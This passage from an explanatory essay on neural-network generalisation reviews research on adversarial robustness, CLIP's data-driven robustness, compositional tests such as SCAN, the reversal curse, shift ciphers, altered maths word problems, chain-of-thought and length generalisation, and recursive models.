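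A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training has therefore made networks resist small changes without giving them the same category boundaries as people.

### Is this the same weakness as failure under natural shift?

Networks fail on slightly altered images and in new places partly for the same reason. A network trained only for accuracy uses whatever predicts the labels, including the grass behind a cow and the invisible patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment. A new camera or a different stain on a tissue slide also alters fine detail, so networks may lose some of their accuracy in new places because they rely on the same fragile, invisible patterns.

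But an attacker searches an enormous number of possible changes for the most harmful one, whereas a natural shift, such as a new camera, involves no such search. In the linear example, the search made the change nearly 400 times as effective. A network can therefore have a weakness in some direction that no natural shift exposes. Nakkiran's "bugs" are examples, since they don't even affect a second network trained on the same data.

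The two weaknesses appear to be different, because a remedy for one does not reliably fix the other. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on Taori and colleagues' video test, even though it raised effective robustness. CLIP performs unusually well on the new photographs in ImageNetV2, but it is still easy to fool on purpose because its class regions fill almost the whole space of possible images.

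## What more data fixes

CLIP provides the strongest evidence that wider training data can help. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures from the web, each paired with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One part of the model turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another turns a text into a list of the same length. Training makes each picture's list similar to the list for its own text and different from the lists for other texts. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's list with the lists for phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest. This lets it classify ImageNet's test pictures without any training on ImageNet.

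OpenAI's researchers tested CLIP on seven natural distribution shifts, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch. ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, made five times as many mistakes on these tests as on ordinary ImageNet pictures. CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%, so their effective robustness (accuracy under shift beyond what their ImageNet accuracy predicts) was far higher than that of earlier networks.

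Fitting just a new last layer to CLIP with ImageNet's training images was enough to weaken this advantage. Its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but its average accuracy across the seven shifts fell slightly. Accuracy improved on ImageNetV2, which was built using ImageNet's procedure, but fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet and 2.8 on sketches.

### Pictures or captions?

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of pictures in it, the captions, the phrases used for classification, and the training objective of matching pictures to captions. Miller and colleagues' experiments had already ruled out size alone.

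To test the effect of the captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures. They trained one model on the pictures and texts with CLIP's method, and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with class labels. The model trained on captions had no more effective robustness than the classifier, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption model's training from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

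They also tried the reverse, keeping varied pictures but removing most of the language. They took about 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr and first trained a network on the photographs alone, by having it match altered copies of the same picture. They then turned it into a classifier using the 1.7 million photographs whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness. Changing the classification phrases did not explain CLIP's robustness either, nor did training on ImageNet with objectives like CLIP's.

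Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the pictures was the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly by making a varied collection much easier to assemble, because nobody has to sort the pictures into fixed classes before training. Consistent with this, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) found in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures relabelled by CLIP was no more robust than usual.

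Captions may still have other benefits. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) points to experiments in which models trained on captions did better than models trained on pictures alone, if the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent. However, those experiments measured how well the models adapted to new tasks, not their effective robustness.

It is also unclear what CLIP's effective robustness means. The usual line comes from networks trained on ImageNet, so it compares their accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy elsewhere, but for CLIP, ImageNet is itself a new source. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that when researchers also used the 15 million Flickr photographs as a reference, none of the models tested was significantly more robust than the others. CLIP may therefore do well mainly because the shifted tests are closer to its training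 data, rather than because it copes better with data far from it.

### How often a concept appears

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured coverage by counting how often each of 4,029 concepts, such as objects and activities, appeared in five collections of captioned pictures. The concepts came from 27 tests, and the largest collection had about 400 million pictures. A picture counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. They then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models trained on the collections, some that classified pictures and others that generated them.

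Performance rose in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so each tenfold increase went with about the same improvement. To see what this implies, suppose a model recognises a concept 30% of the time after 100 examples and gains ten points per tenfold increase:

accuracy (%) = 30 + 10 × log₁₀(examples / 100).

If a model recognises a concept with 30% accuracy after training on 100 examples, and gains 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase, it needs 100 million examples to reach 90%. That is a million times as many, so if the concept's share of the web stays the same, the whole collection must also grow a millionfold. A collection of 400 million pictures would have to grow to 400 trillion, or about 50,000 for every person alive. The actual gain per tenfold increase varies between models and tests, and the trend cannot continue past 100%.

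Common concepts are also more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. To check whether this explained the pattern, Udandarao and colleagues used a collection of 200 million pictures from which the 50 million most similar to the test pictures had been removed. Accuracy was substantially lower, but it still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency.

However, the line compares different concepts, so it is only indirect evidence of what adding examples of one concept would do. The rare concepts include the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which are probably harder to tell from their relatives than a dog is from a car. Some of the slope may therefore reflect the difficulty of the rare concepts rather than a lack of examples.

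### Removing sketches from the training data

If CLIP does well on a test because its training data cover it, removing the training pictures that resemble the test's should make it do badly. Exact and near copies of test pictures made little difference. OpenAI's researchers checked 35 test datasets and found that an average of 3.2% of the test pictures had such a copy in the training data. These copies raised the overall score by at most 0.6 points on any dataset.

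Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, also removed training pictures that were merely similar to test pictures. They combined ImageNet's training set with about 200 million pictures from LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. For each sketch in ImageNet-Sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that resembled the sketch more closely than that picture did. The remaining collection was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet's training set was.

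A CLIP model trained after 8.3 million pictures were removed from its training data classified 44.8% of the test sketches correctly, compared with 50.2% before the removal. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary images, would be expected to get about 14%, so CLIP kept most of its advantage.

But deleting dog sketches that resembled a test picture still left sketches of other animals. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole style. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand as natural photographs, *renditions* (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Even the 2023 collection that had been pruned against six tests at once contained at least 6.4% renditions.

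The researchers then trained CLIP models on three sets of 57 million pictures. After removing test pictures that were in the wrong category, they tested the models on photographs and renditions.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

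Removing the renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half, and putting some back restored it. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, so there was no sign that more photographs alone would close the gap. But the model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness on shifted tests of photographs as one trained on the full mix.

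The two studies draw nearly opposite conclusions. The first concludes that CLIP learned more general features from a large and diverse dataset, while the second attributes much of its success on renditions to the renditions in its training data. Their measurements are compatible, though. CLIP needed some sketches in its training data, but not ones very similar to the test sketches. It may be able to recognise a sketch of a dog by combining what it learned from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats, a possibility the first study left open.

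This would make the coverage problem much smaller, because the training data would have to include every object and every style but not every combination. The 2024 experiments give this idea some support. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

### Eight colours or 216

Del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, tested such combinations using generated pictures of three to ten objects, each a cube, cylinder or sphere. A network received a picture and a written description of it, and had to fill in words hidden from the description, such as an object's shape. Spheres came in every colour during training, but some colours never appeared on cubes and others never appeared on cylinders. The researchers then tested the network on the combinations left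 out of training.

They kept the number of training pictures at 75,000 and varied the number of colours.

| Colours in training | Shape accuracy, familiar combinations | Shape accuracy, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.6% |
| 27 | 96.9% | 1.5% |
| 64 | 96.9% | 48.5% |
| 125 | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| 216 | 96.3% | 90.0% |

Guessing among the three shapes would give about 33%. A score of 0.6% means the network was using colour to infer shape, so it almost always labelled a new combination with a shape it had already seen in that colour.

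More pictures with the same eight colours did not improve accuracy on new combinations, which was 2.1% with an eighth of the training set and 0.6% with all of it. With 216 colours, a quarter of the training set gave 81.0% accuracy. The number of pictures still mattered up to a point, because the network scored only 45% even on familiar combinations when it was trained on an eighth of the 216-colour set.

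Training on more colours can help a network recognise shapes. Del Río and colleagues expected that a longer list of colour and shape combinations would be harder to memorise, which would favour learning the two attributes separately. If this were because the network runs out of room to memorise, a smaller network should do better with eight colours, but shrinking it lowered accuracy on new combinations to zero. Doubling the width of the network trained on 216 colours raised its accuracy to 93.5%.

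A better explanation is *mutual information*, which here measures how much an object's colour reveals about its shape. The researchers varied it by changing how many colours cubes and cylinders shared. The network usually did better on new combinations when colour revealed less about shape. But more colours helped even when the mutual information was similar, so mutual information cannot be the whole explanation.

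The networks that generalised well also represented shape more consistently. Changing a cube into a cylinder altered their internal representations in a similar way whatever the object's colour. This resembles the finding by Uselis and colleagues that networks trained on many combinations of attributes represent an object as the sum of its separate attributes.

Here, training on more colours gave the network a prior by making it favour rules that separate shape from colour, even though that separation was not built into the architecture. Some of the improvement may also come from ordinary coverage, since 216 colours include many similar shades and a new cube may look almost the same as one from training.

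Other changes to the colours had smaller effects. With 64 colours, randomly shifting the hues in each training picture raised shape accuracy on new combinations from 48.5% to 63.8%. Limiting each picture to three colours raised it to 63.3%, but made the network worse at naming colours. Neither change helped with eight colours. All these methods depended on knowing that colour was the misleading attribute. In some tasks, discussed in the next section, more varied data can also make the wrong rule easier to learn.

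### Does scale close the gap with people?

Geirhos and colleagues (2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy images. The models' training sets ranged from about a million pictures to almost a billion. Larger training sets improved accuracy more than newer architectures or training objectives did. Several models trained on 14 million pictures or more did at least as well as people on average.

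These larger sets were also more varied, so the comparison does not show that volume alone was responsible. Networks trained to match altered copies of pictures handled noise and low contrast unusually well, but ordinary classifiers trained with the same alterations did just as well, which suggests that the added variety helped.

Similar accuracy does not mean that models and people find the same pictures difficult. To measure this, Geirhos and colleagues counted two observers as agreeing on a picture if both got it right or both got it wrong, then corrected for chance:

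error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two observers who each classify 95% of pictures correctly would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of pictures if their mistakes were unrelated. If they actually agree on 95%, their error consistency is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. A score of 1 would mean they make mistakes on exactly the same pictures.

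On 12 of the 17 sets, more accurate models did not make more human-like mistakes. On the other five, which included sketches and silhouettes, people were more robust than most models. There, more accurate models did make more human-like mistakes, and models trained on more data tended to do better on both measures.

People in this experiment saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so they might have done better with more time. In a 2025 experiment with 58 vision models, Li and colleagues gave people two and a half seconds, and the best models still did about as well as they did. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, the distorted pictures in that experiment were about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it. Training on varied data can therefore help even with some distortions that the web rarely contains, but the improvement is uneven, as the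 2026 silhouette results show.

### Rare cases and synthetic data

Even a dataset of 400 million images can lack something as ordinary as handwritten digits. The original CLIP, trained on a dataset of that size, recognised only 88% of the digits in MNIST, a standard test on which a simple linear classifier using raw pixels does better. OpenAI's researchers searched CLIP's training data and found almost no similar images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* calls it "a naive assumption" that a large and varied dataset will make all data effectively in-distribution. Once someone notices that handwritten digits are missing, adding them would probably fix this failure.

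Collecting more of the web is an inefficient way to fill such gaps. Udandarao and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the concepts they studied were extremely rare in the training datasets. The same concepts tended to be rare in each dataset, even though the datasets differed greatly in size and in how they were filtered. Another dataset would therefore mostly add examples of concepts that were already common.

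The researchers built a test from about 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose. It is less clear how much of the narrowing came from model size and how much from better training data.

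Udandarao and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a similar pattern in text, linking how often information appears in training data to how well language models answer questions and reason about numbers. People have written only a finite amount of text, so if a developer already trains on a tenth of what is usable, the collection can grow tenfold only once. On the illustrative line above, that would add ten points for a rare subject. Further improvement would have to come from learning more from each example or from text that people did not write.

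*Synthetic data* are examples that a program or another model generates. Developers can choose how often each concept appears in them, but models still need many examples. Udandarao and colleagues found that performance still rose with the logarithm of a concept's frequency in models trained on 30 million synthetic pictures and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts.

The generator also has to produce correct examples. When the researchers prompted three image generators for rare concepts, the pictures were often wrong, including those of the ocarina, a small wind instrument, and a bird called the chuck-will's-widow. A classifier trained on those pictures would learn the generator's mistakes. Newer generators may draw both correctly, but any generator trained only on web pictures will have seen few examples of things that rarely appear on the web.

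Synthetic data can add coverage when the generator has reliable information that the training set lacks. Del Río and colleagues' program could draw any shape in any colour because its rules specified the two separately. Bartoldson and colleagues' generated pictures probably helped for a similar reason, since image generators can draw CIFAR-10's ten common classes well. KataGo's self-play games were also synthetic, but they added little coverage of the positions it plays badly.

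## Learning rules and recombining known parts

Can a network learn from examples to follow rules like those in del Río and colleagues' program, which handled shape and colour separately? The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn considered a version of this question in 1988, long before deep learning became practical, and were sceptical.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument starts from *systematicity*, the observation that anyone who can understand some sentences can also understand others made from the same parts. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary", for example, also understands "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain if the mind has a rule for combining a subject, a verb and an object, and can put any suitable word in each place. But they thought that networks merely learn associations. One could train a network to handle both sentences or, just as easily,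 only the first, so the theory that minds are networks does not explain why people always understand both.

### A network that learns to copy

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested a similar worry in 1998 by training small networks to copy binary numbers, so that the correct output for 0110 was 0110. Each network had one input unit and one output unit per digit, with a layer of hidden units in between. All the training numbers were even, so their last digit was always 0.

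The networks learned to copy even binary numbers, including new ones. But when given an odd one, such as 0111, they tended to output 0110. People who see a few of the same examples usually guess that the rule is to copy every number.

The failure follows from how gradient descent changes a weight:

change in weight = −step size × error signal × value of the input to that weight.

The last input was 0 in every example, so the weights leading out of it never changed from their random starting values. The correct last output was also 0 every time, so training adjusted the weights leading into it until it gave 0 whatever the other digits were. The other outputs learned to copy, but this could not help the last one, because the weights into each output unit are adjusted using only that unit's errors. Training on more even numbers would not have changed this.

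"Copy every digit" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" fit the training data equally well, so the rule is underspecified. A network that used the same weights for every digit would have got the odd numbers right, because what it learned from the first three digits would also apply to the fourth.

In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus argues that today's much larger networks have the same weakness, calling them "lousy at outliers". One of his examples is a crash involving a driverless system and an overturned double trailer. The engineer Phil Koopman explained that the system had not been trained on pictures of overturned double trailers, whereas a person would have seen that something big was in the road. Marcus wants systems that combine networks with explicit symbolic rules. Such a rule lets English speakers form the past tense of a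 verb they have never heard, as in "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev".

The copying experiment shows that the mechanism is real, but it's hard to turn that into a prediction about large models. Marcus says that large models fail on inputs "far enough" from the training examples, but he doesn't say how to measure the distance. A model trained on much of the web has seen copying in so many forms that an odd number is no longer an outlier, and AI systems have since mastered puzzles and games built to be new.

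### Jump twice

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested whether newer networks had overcome the problem. Its test, SCAN, consists of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions, using six possible actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes "turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk".

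The experiments used recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the standard design for machine translation. The results depended heavily on which commands were withheld from training.

| Commands in the test | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
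| Combinations with "turn left", which appeared only alone in training | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", which appeared only alone in training | 1.2% |

In the first test, even a network trained on a random 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. But a random sample includes most of the pieces that make up the other commands, such as "jump right twice", so the network mainly had to join familiar pieces.

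"Jump" was much harder than "turn left" because the network saw left turns in many other commands, such as "walk left", but saw the jump action only as the translation of the single word "jump". Lake and Baroni compared the network's internal representations of different commands on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. "Run" and "look" scored 0.73, but the closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15. The network had not learned that "jump" was the same kind of word as "run", so what it had learned about "run twice" did not help it with "jump twice".

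Adding eight combinations with "jump" to the training data raised accuracy on the others to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. The network could learn to use the new verb, but only gradually. It also made mistakes with "turn left" that a person who understands the words would be unlikely to make. For example, it handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

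Later studies mostly supported these findings. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) found similar failures when only the combination of words was new. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but their errors still followed no clear pattern. A good score on SCAN may not prove much, because networks that did well on it did not always do well when Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed the task in *Jump to better conclusions* and had them turn actions back into commands.

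### Training on many small languages

In their first paper, Lake and Baroni suggested training a network in many environments with similar rules, so that it would have to discover what the environments had in common. They tried this with a standard transformer in a 2023 *Nature* paper.

Each training exercise used a new, randomly generated miniature language. The network received a few made-up instructions with their meanings, which were rows of coloured symbols, and had to work out the meanings of new instructions. A word that stood for a red circle in one exercise might mean "repeat three times" in the next, so memorising word meanings did not help. The network had to learn how to infer meanings from the examples and combine them.

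Lake and Baroni then gave the network and 25 people the same test, with 14 examples to study. People gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. The network also made similar kinds of mistakes to people, though this is less surprising because its training exercises included human-like mistakes. Networks trained this way also got more than 99% of SCAN's "jump" combinations right, but they failed completely on SCAN's longer sequences.

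This answers part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection, since an ordinary network can acquire systematic behaviour without built-in machinery for handling symbols. The prior came from the training exercises, which left the network with few ways to succeed except by combining words systematically. Del Río and colleagues' 216 colours had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Coverage still matters, but of languages instead of sentences. A new language has to work roughly like the ones in training, and practice on short sequences did not teach the network to produce long ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the network is systematic only because somebody chose its exercises carefully.

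Large language models may get similar practice by accident. Many documents introduce their own names and terms, then use them in new combinations, so a model has to learn to pick them up from context. This could be why models often handle information in a prompt more flexibly than information they learned in training.

### Facts that work in one direction

The *reversal curse* is an example of that difference. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 wordings of each. When facts had the description first in training, as in this example, the model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When facts had the name first, the model was no more likely to produce the right name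 from the description than a random name. Increasing the training set from 3,000 examples to 40,000 didn't help.

The same thing seemed to happen with real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79% of the celebrities on a list, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. But when the fact was in the prompt, GPT-4 could reverse it easily.

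In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared learning from a prompt with learning from further training, using Gemini 1.5 Flash. After ordinary further training on Berglund and colleagues' facts, the model got almost none of the reversed questions right. With the whole training set in its prompt, it got nearly all of them right. The researchers then had a model add rephrasings, reversals and other inferences to the training data. Training on this larger set worked about as well as putting the facts in the prompt. In effect, the model's better prior for reading prompts had supplied the examples missing from the original training data.

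*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the reversal curse to word order. Its models had learned how inverse relations work, and when training included facts in both orders, the gap almost disappeared. But a model that answers correctly in both directions may still have stored two separate facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), training models to fill in hidden parts of a sentence reduced the reversal curse, but their internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart.

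Extra data can also teach the wrong rule. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that adding statements linking each name to itself raised accuracy on reversed questions to about 50% when the statements were written in one format. With another format, the model learned to copy names instead of learning the reversals, and it answered "Bob" about 60% of the time when asked who Bob's wife was.

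Recent models have much less trouble recalling real facts in reverse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Among the facts it could reproduce when shown the passage leading up to them, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse when answering without intermediate reasoning. Letting it reason first reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. Reversed questions were also no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers, so the models had stored the link between the two names but had more trouble recalling it in one direction.

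This test differs from Berglund and colleagues' test on invented facts, because the web may well contain many of the Wikipedia facts in both orders. GPT-5's small gap therefore doesn't show that it could reverse a fact that appeared in only one order in its training data.

### Common and rare ciphers

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, so common tasks and sentences might be easier for them than rare ones. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* with shift ciphers, which move each letter forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 2 turns "cat" into "ecv".

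GPT-4 correctly decoded 82% of sentences when each letter had been shifted one place along the alphabet and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13, and less than 3% with every other shift. The rule is the same for every shift, but 1, 3 and 13 are by far the most common on the web, partly because Julius Caesar used 3 and online forums use 13 to hide text such as spoilers. Even with a shift of 13, accuracy fell from 51% to 13% when the hidden message was an unlikely sequence of words. GPT-4's answers seemed to depend on which sentences were plausible as well as on the encoded letters. For example, it once decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

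A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early model trained to reason in steps before answering. When the message was a likely sentence, the model did about equally well on common and rare shifts. When the message was unlikely, it still did better on the common shift. Accuracy fell from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely. The model also wrote more reasoning for the rare shifts. Working in steps had clearly brought it closer to following the rule, but familiar text still influenced its answers.

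No later retest of these ciphers seems to have appeared, so the 2024 figures should not be taken as a description of current models.

### Altered word problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) looked for the same weakness in school mathematics. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular test, into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same solution steps. All 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, although GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names.

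Mirzadeh and colleagues also added statements that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as that some of the fruit in a counting problem was smaller than average. This reduced the models' accuracy by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They found it telling that a model's score varied between the 50 sets of 100 problems, by more than 12 points for one small model and about 15 for another. But suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others. The standard deviation of its score on 100 problems is

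√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. A spread of 12 or 15 points is therefore no sign of unusual sensitivity to names and numbers.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined the drop in average accuracy with stricter statistics. Five models no longer showed a difference between the original problems and the new versions with any prompt tested. The study covered only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways and to different degrees. Changes of format and wording had little effect on the stronger models, although GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, did very badly when the prompt contained a lot of extra material. Superficial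 changes to a school problem therefore no longer reliably make a good model fail. The large drops caused by irrelevant statements are harder to attribute to chance, but they were also measured on models from 2024.

### Reasoning in steps under a shift

If writing out intermediate steps before the answer, called *chain of thought*, helps models follow rules, does the reasoning itself generalise? In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch so they knew exactly what the models had seen.

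The models had to transform short strings of letters using two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each task applied two operations in a row, and the models learned to write out the intermediate string as well as the answer.

The models were 100% accurate on familiar pairs of operations. But when they were trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice, they got only 0.01% of examples entirely right. They wrote the correct reasoning and then gave the wrong answer. In another test, they learned the two different operations in one order and then had to apply them in reverse. They always wrote the wrong steps but gave the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result.

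Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters so that the result had four. However, a model quickly learned a new task during further training in which only about 0.015% of the data came from that task.

Zhao and colleagues call the apparent reasoning a "mirage" that depends on similarity to the training data. They support this with a theorem in which the upper limit on a model's error rises with the distance between the training and test distributions. But as with Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the error itself need not rise.

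The training tasks were also very narrow. Training on only three pairs of operations does little to teach a model that any operation can follow any other, whereas Lake and Baroni's 2023 network was given a new language in every exercise. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they gave two existing models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, further training on the letter tasks, so the failure isn't limited to tiny networks. Still, the reversal curse is also worst after further training on narrow data. The experiments don't show how a large model would do if the prompt explained the two operations, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with the leading models of 2026.

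### Why long sums are harder than short ones

*Length generalisation* means applying a known procedure to longer inputs than those in training. Children who learn to add column by column can then add numbers of any length. A transformer trained on short sums can fail on slightly longer ones because it may have learned to locate digits in a way that works only for short numbers.

To add the hundreds in 347+285, a model has to combine the 3 and the 2, which are four characters apart. Matching digits are three characters apart in a sum of two-digit numbers, and in general the distance is the number of digits plus one. A model trained to add numbers of up to three digits can learn to combine digits that are two, three or four characters apart. To add ten-digit numbers, it would have to combine digits eleven characters apart, which it has never done and would not learn from more three-digit sums.

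One remedy is to change how the model represents position. A transformer normally receives each character with a label giving its place in the text. In *Position coupling* (2024), Cho and colleagues gave the same label to digits in the same column of a sum. The model could then learn to add digits with matching labels, however far apart they were. After training on sums of up to 30 digits, a small transformer could add numbers of up to 200 digits. This is a strong prior, but whoever designs the labels has to know which characters belong together.

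Another remedy is to let the model write down its intermediate results as a chain of thought. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite research suggesting that this gives the transformer extra memory, which makes up for some of the limits of its design. But longer problems need longer chains of thought, which can exceed the lengths seen in training.

### When seeing more makes the wrong rule easier

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models should often see less of their own work. An ordinary chain of thought is one growing text, and the model can look back at all of it. A *recursive model* opens an empty context for each subproblem, solves it there, and passes only the answer back. To calculate (2 × 2)² + 1, for example, it would work out 2 × 2 in one context and pass only the 4 back to the context that does the squaring.

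To compare the two, Yang and colleagues measure how many bits it takes to describe a rule, and assume that a learner picks the shortest rule that fits its training data. For new examples from the training distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ (length of the rule in bits × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / number of examples.

With a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limit on the error rate is 0.7%. An ordinary transformer can imitate a recursive one by identifying which parts of the text belong to the current subproblem and ignoring the rest. This lengthens the rule by at most a roughly constant factor. If the length doubles, the limit rises only to 1.4%, so access to the whole text does little harm as long as the distribution stays the same.

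The shortest rule that fits the training data can fail after a distribution shift. Suppose a learner has to recognise strings that consist of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and has seen every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of those two strings may be shorter than a rule for counting and comparing, but it rejects 000111. A full chain of thought gives a learner many more ways to fit the training data with a short but wrong rule. For example, if a number from an early step happens to equal the final answer throughout training, copying it is simpler than doing the calculation.

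The main theorem gives a condition under which this must cause an error. Suppose a model given the full context learns a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that uses only the current subproblem. Then the model will get at least one training subproblem wrong when it appears alone, despite solving it correctly in its original context. If the rule gave the same answers without the context, it would itself be a fitting rule that uses only the subproblem, which contradicts the assumption that all such rules are longer.

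A recursive model can't make this mistake, because its input excludes the context around each subproblem. If it solves a subproblem correctly in training, it will also solve it correctly inside any larger problem. This guarantee doesn't cover subproblems that weren't in its training.

Yang and colleagues tested this with small six-layer transformers that evaluated nested arithmetic expressions and gave the last digit of the result. Both kinds of model learned from the same worked solutions and became nearly perfect on new expressions of lengths they had seen in training. The researchers then tested them on expressions that needed longer solutions.

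| Length of the working, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing one of ten digits would be right about 10% of the time. The recursive model did worse on the longest problems because some of their subproblems were also longer than any in training.

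Yang and colleagues planted six shortcuts in the training data to find out whether the ordinary models were using shortcuts. In one, a number from deep inside the calculation always matched the final answer. When the two no longer matched, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7%, and it gave the planted number as its answer in 92.7% of cases. The recursive model still got 87.3% right. Across all six shortcuts, the ordinary models scored at most 14.7% after the change, and the recursive ones scored at least 86%.

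These models were small, and their training data marked where every subproblem began and ended. Arithmetic also divides into independent parts. But in a legal case or a large program, a detail that seems irrelevant to one part may matter, and a model whose context omits it will make a different kind of mistake. Developers already build AI systems that handle parts of a task in separate contexts, but these experiments don't test whether large models learn better rules that way.

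## Building structure into the learner

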